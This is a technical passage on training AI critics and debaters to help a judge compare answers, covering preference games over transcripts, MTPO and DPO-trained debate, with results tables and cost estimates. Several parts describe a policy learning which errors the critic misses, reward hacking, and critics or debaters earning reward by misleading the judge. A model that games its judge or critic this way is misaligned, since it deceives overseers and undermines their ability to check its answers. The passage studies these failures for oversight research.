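A developer can also help the judge without changing the players. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recounts that in 2022 Saunders and colleagues collected people's written critiques of texts and trained a language model to imitate them. The model's critiques helped both people and other models find problems. In 2024, McAleese and colleagues used RLHF to train a critic to find bugs in code written by models, and raters who used it caught more bugs than those who didn't.

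In a preference game with criticism, the judge reads a critique c of the two answers before comparing them, so P(y ≻ y' | x) becomes P(y ≻ y' | x, c). If the critic is frozen, averaging over its critiques gives a new preference function, and the analysis of the equilibrium stays the same. The policy is then trained toward answers that this better-informed judge prefers.

However, the policy can learn which errors the critic misses. Suppose a sound objection lowers the probability that the judge prefers a false answer to T from 0.7 to 0.2. The critic detects the flaw in one version of the false answer 60% of the time, but in a second version only 10% of the time. The judge then prefers the first version to T with probability 0.40 and the second with probability 0.65. Training therefore favors the second version, and a good average score for the critic on old answers would not reveal this.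 This fits Kenton and colleagues' preliminary finding that frozen critics did no better than the judge alone.

So the critic probably has to keep learning, and the result depends on its reward. Researchers have tried several:

- *Human approval or human-found errors.* *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025) describes McAleese and colleagues' critic, CriticGPT, as learning from errors that people had identified in code. This works only where people can find or recognise the errors.
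- *Labels for each step.* *DeepCritic* (2025) first trains a mathematics critic on about 4,500 example critiques. It then rewards the critic for finding wrong steps, using either 40,700 examples with human labels or 14,200 automatic ones. The automatic labels come from sampling many continuations to estimate whether a step is correct, which is hard to do without a way to check the final answer.
- *A better revision.* In its own method, *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* has a model revise its answer after reading the critique, and the critic earns more when a judge prefers the revision. A critique can then earn reward by telling the writer to add whatever the judge overrates.
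- *Agreement with people's critiques.* *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) considers judges that write a critique of two answers before choosing one. It compares the critique with one written by a person, because a judge can choose the right answer for a wrong reason. To explore ways of doing this automatically, the researchers labelled critiques for 49 pairs of answers by hand, which is a small set.
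- *The judge's verdict.* In Kenton and colleagues' debates, the critic earns whatever the proposer loses, which needs no labels.

The first four rewards are meant to make the critic accurate, and each needs some source of truth or preference from outside the contest. Only the last can still work when nobody knows the correct answer, but the model that gave the answer must then be able to reply, because the critic has an incentive to mislead. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* similarly argues that a rater who can't tell whether a critique is sound may need another model to critique it, and that debate is the natural extension.

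### A preference game over transcripts

The players can also write the objections themselves. Let a strategy σ specify an answer, an objection for every answer the rival might give, and a reply to every objection. Two strategies together produce a transcript h, and J(x, h) is the probability that the judge names the first player the winner after reading it. The payoff is

$$V(\sigma, \sigma') = \mathbb{E}_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{h \sim (\sigma, \sigma')}\big[J(x, h)\big]$$

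If the players' speaking order is random, V(σ, σ') and V(σ', σ) add up to 1, as the payoffs do when the judge compares two answers. There are only finitely many strategies because the texts have limited length, so von Neumann's theorem still applies, and some mixture of strategies wins at least half the time against every rival.

As in the earlier result about Condorcet winners, if one strategy beats every other more than half the time, both players use it at equilibrium. A strategy is now a whole way of debating, so a false answer has to survive the best objection as well as look good beside the truth. This game has all the features of debate, and with a fixed number of turns it is the 2018 game. Mathematically, preference games and debate therefore differ only in what the players may say before the verdict.

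The difficulty is the number of strategies. Even with only ten possible answers and ten possible objections, a player has to choose an objection for each of 100 pairs of answers, so there are 10¹⁰⁰ different plans for the objections alone. A practical algorithm has to learn each turn separately and find a way to credit an early statement for its effect on the final verdict.

An objection may look devastating but fail once it is answered, so it is hard to judge before the reply. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Shani et al., 2024) solves a similar problem in a related game. A rater who judges single turns of a conversation might mark down a chatbot for asking a question instead of answering, because she can't see how much better the next answer will be. In the paper's game, two copies of a policy each hold a separate conversation with a user, and the judge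 compares the finished conversations.

Their algorithm, MTPO, gives each possible statement y at a point s in the conversation a value Q(s, y). This is the probability that the judge will prefer the finished conversation to one that the rival holds from the beginning, minus the KL penalties still to come. The policy then changes at every point according to

$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid s) \propto \mu(y \mid s)^{\alpha\eta}\,\pi_t(y \mid s)^{1 - \alpha\eta}\,e^{\eta\,Q(s,y)}$$

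Here μ is the reference model, α is the strength of the penalty and η is the step size. The local updates add up to progress in the whole game, partly because the penalty for a conversation is the expected sum of the penalties for its turns. Shani and colleagues prove that the equilibrium is unique and that the latest policy approaches it, so there is no need to average over earlier rounds. For H turns, the KL divergence from the equilibrium after t rounds is at most

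$$\frac{32\,H\,B^2}{\alpha^2\,(t+1)}, \qquad B = \max\{4\alpha H \log(1/\mu_{\min}),\,1\}$$

where μ_min is the smallest non-zero probability that the reference model gives any statement. Longer conversations make this much worse. With α = 0.1 and ten equally likely statements at each turn, guaranteeing a divergence of at most 0.1 takes about 32,000 rounds for one turn and 730,000 for three. Once the logarithm determines B, the number of rounds grows with the cube of the number of turns. As with SPPO's guarantee, the bound is too loose to be useful for real text.

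The version for language models also drops some of the proof's assumptions. A second network estimates the values, and the training loss leaves out the term that keeps each policy close to the previous one. The method still worked well in a simulated lesson, where a teacher model explained a topic to a student model. With Gemini Ultra as the judge, conversations from the best 3-billion-parameter teacher beat those from a teacher trained with multi-turn RLHF 86% of the time.

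The same experiment suggests that a preference game can do worse than RLHF when the judge is inaccurate. When the judge rated single turns, Nash-MD won only 37% of comparisons with RLHF. Shani and colleagues think that the single-turn preference model was very inaccurate, and that Nash-MD moved toward its equilibrium while RLHF stayed closer to its starting point.

The theorem doesn't cover debate, because the student in these lessons stays fixed during training, while a debater's rival changes its objections as the debater changes its answers. The transcript game still has an equilibrium, but showing that turn-by-turn updates reach it would require a separate proof.

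### Training debaters with DPO

*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* shows that preference optimisation can at least train models to argue. Arnesen, Rein and Michael used questions about short stories that the debaters could read and the judge couldn't. They assigned one debater the right answer and the other the most tempting wrong one. Each debater wrote an opening speech without seeing the other's, then a second speech after reading both openings. A tool checked their quotations against the story.

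The debater was an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, and the judge was GPT-4-Turbo. Before debate training, the judge sided with a lone adviser 72% of the time, although half the advisers defended a wrong answer. The researchers therefore fine-tuned the judge on people's verdicts until its probabilities were well calibrated. They also trained the debater on examples from people and GPT-4 before starting self-play.

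DPO needs pairs of texts written in response to the same prompt, and a debate doesn't naturally contain any. The solution was to make the debate branch:

1. One debater writes two alternative openings, and the other writes one.
2. This produces two versions of the debate. In each, the first debater writes two alternative second speeches and the other again writes one.
3. The judge reads the four resulting transcripts and gives its confidence in the first debater's answer.
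4. Each second speech gets the confidence from its own transcript, and each opening gets the average from the two transcripts that contain it.

Suppose one opening leads to confidences of 0.8 and 0.6 and the other to 0.5 and 0.3. The openings score 0.7 and 0.4, which gives one preference pair, and the second speeches give two more. Ordinary DPO would record only which speech won. Arnesen and colleagues instead trained the model to prefer the speech with confidence c₀ to the speech with confidence c₁ with probability

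$$\frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(-\gamma\,(c_0 - c_1)\big)}$$

With the paper's setting of γ = 7, the better opening in this example gets 89%. Using the size of the difference produced stronger debaters than using only the winner. Each of the two training rounds added 7,512 pairs from 1,252 questions, which required about 10,000 verdicts.

The final model beat the starting model in 82.5% of debates. The judge's accuracy rose by about four percentage points, although training didn't reward the debaters for making the judge accurate. Training also made advisers who argued without an opponent more convincing, but it didn't make the judge more accurate.

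### How much did the objections help?

The study's stronger baselines are its most useful part for comparing the two games. In one, two advisers argued for opposite answers and the judge rated each case separately. In another, the judge read both cases together, but neither adviser had seen the other's case. The table gives the judge's accuracy on 433 questions, averaged over models from different stages of training. "Easier" questions are the two thirds that the debater answered correctly before self-play.

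| What the judge reads | All questions | Easier | Harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| One adviser | 68% | 73.5% | 56.7% |
| Two advisers, rated separately | 72% | 79.2% | 59.3% |
| Two advisers, side by side | 75% | 82.2% | 62.0% |
| Debate | 77% | 82.5% | 65.7% |

Seven of the nine points separating debate from a lone adviser come from hearing both sides and comparing them, which a preference game also allows. Only the other two could come from the debaters' interaction. Arnesen and colleagues found little evidence that refutation changed the judge's mind. Judges were just as accurate when separately trained models debated for a single turn, with no chance to respond. *NYU Debate Training Update* (2024), an earlier report on the project, also found that advisers who never interacted could match the benefits of single-turn debate.

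A single-turn debate is a preference game over arguments. Each player writes without seeing the other's argument, and the judge picks the more convincing case. Its success here suggests competition alone can teach good habits. During training, the two-turn debaters nearly doubled the number of words they quoted from the story, while the advisers seemed to quote less and repeated themselves more. The debaters' improvement also carried over better to GPT-4o, a judge they hadn't trained with. A baseless claim may look worse next to a case with evidence, even if nobody points out that it is baseless.

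This result seems to conflict with Kenton and colleagues' mathematics test, in which a preference game led to faster reward hacking. The tasks probably explain much of the difference. A judge who can't read the story mainly needs quotations, which two competing players supply without any criticism, whereas a judge who already has the whole proof needs someone to find the bad step. Interaction may also matter more as questions get harder, since the gap between debate and side-by-side advisers was 3.7 points on the harder questions and only 0.3 on the easier ones. But small debaters may also just have been bad at refutation.

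A full preference game over transcripts would branch one step earlier, into two alternative answers. DPO could then train the choice of answer and the arguments for it together, and an answer's score would be the average confidence over all the debates that followed it.

### Can cycles come back?

Debate can't remove a cycle that comes from differences in taste, and a judge's errors can create cycles too. Suppose debate exposes the flaw in a false answer F₁, so the true answer T beats F₁ 80% of the time. A second false answer, F₂, has a flaw that is hard to explain, and it beats T 60% of the time. But F₁ and F₂ contradict each other in a way that makes F₂ look foolish, so F₁ beats F₂ 70% of the time, which completes the cycle.

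At equilibrium, the policy gives T a third of the time, F₁ a sixth and F₂ half. The player defending T could prevent this by making the point against F₂ that the comparison with F₁ makes obvious. Since debaters can say anything, such a cycle lasts only if they fail to find that point or it doesn't persuade the judge. If T beats every rival after debate, T is the Condorcet winner and any cycle among the false answers doesn't matter.

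Debaters can also cycle through the same strategies if they forget how to catch lies, as Irving and colleagues feared. Arnesen and colleagues combined the data from both training rounds, which might help prevent this, but two rounds are too few to reveal a cycle.

### The price in verdicts

Criticism adds work to each comparison. The table below estimates the judge's work for one prompt if a developer compares every pair among five answers, as SPPO does. The rows for criticism and debate are calculations from the methods described here, since nobody has reported running them in this form.

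| Method | Text written besides the answers | Verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| SPPO, five answers | None | 10 |
| Leader and follower, two answers | None | 1 |
| Five answers, with a critique of each | 5 critiques | 10 |
| Five answers, two-turn debate for each pair | 40 speeches | 10 |
| The same, with branching for both sides | 180 speeches | 80 |

MNPO needs no extra verdicts, although the developer has to keep earlier models and calculate each answer's probability under them. With branching, the number of transcripts doubles each time the learner speaks. If the learner chooses an answer, raises an objection and gives a reply, the developer needs eight transcripts to get seven preference pairs. Debate verdicts also take longer because the judge has to read the speeches.

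The extra text can mislead the judge. A follower can gain reward from cosmetic changes that look like improvements, and a critic can gain it from spurious objections. In a transcript game, the same model learns to attack, defend and answer, so if it finds a trick that fools the judge in one role, it may use that trick in the others.

Holding debates only when two answers disagree would reduce the number of verdicts needed, but it would miss cases where both players make the same mistake. If the policy gives the wrong answer F 99% of the time, 98% of pairs contain F twice, and a player who exposes the error damages its own answer as much as its rival's. A critic with no answer of its own can attack F whenever it appears.
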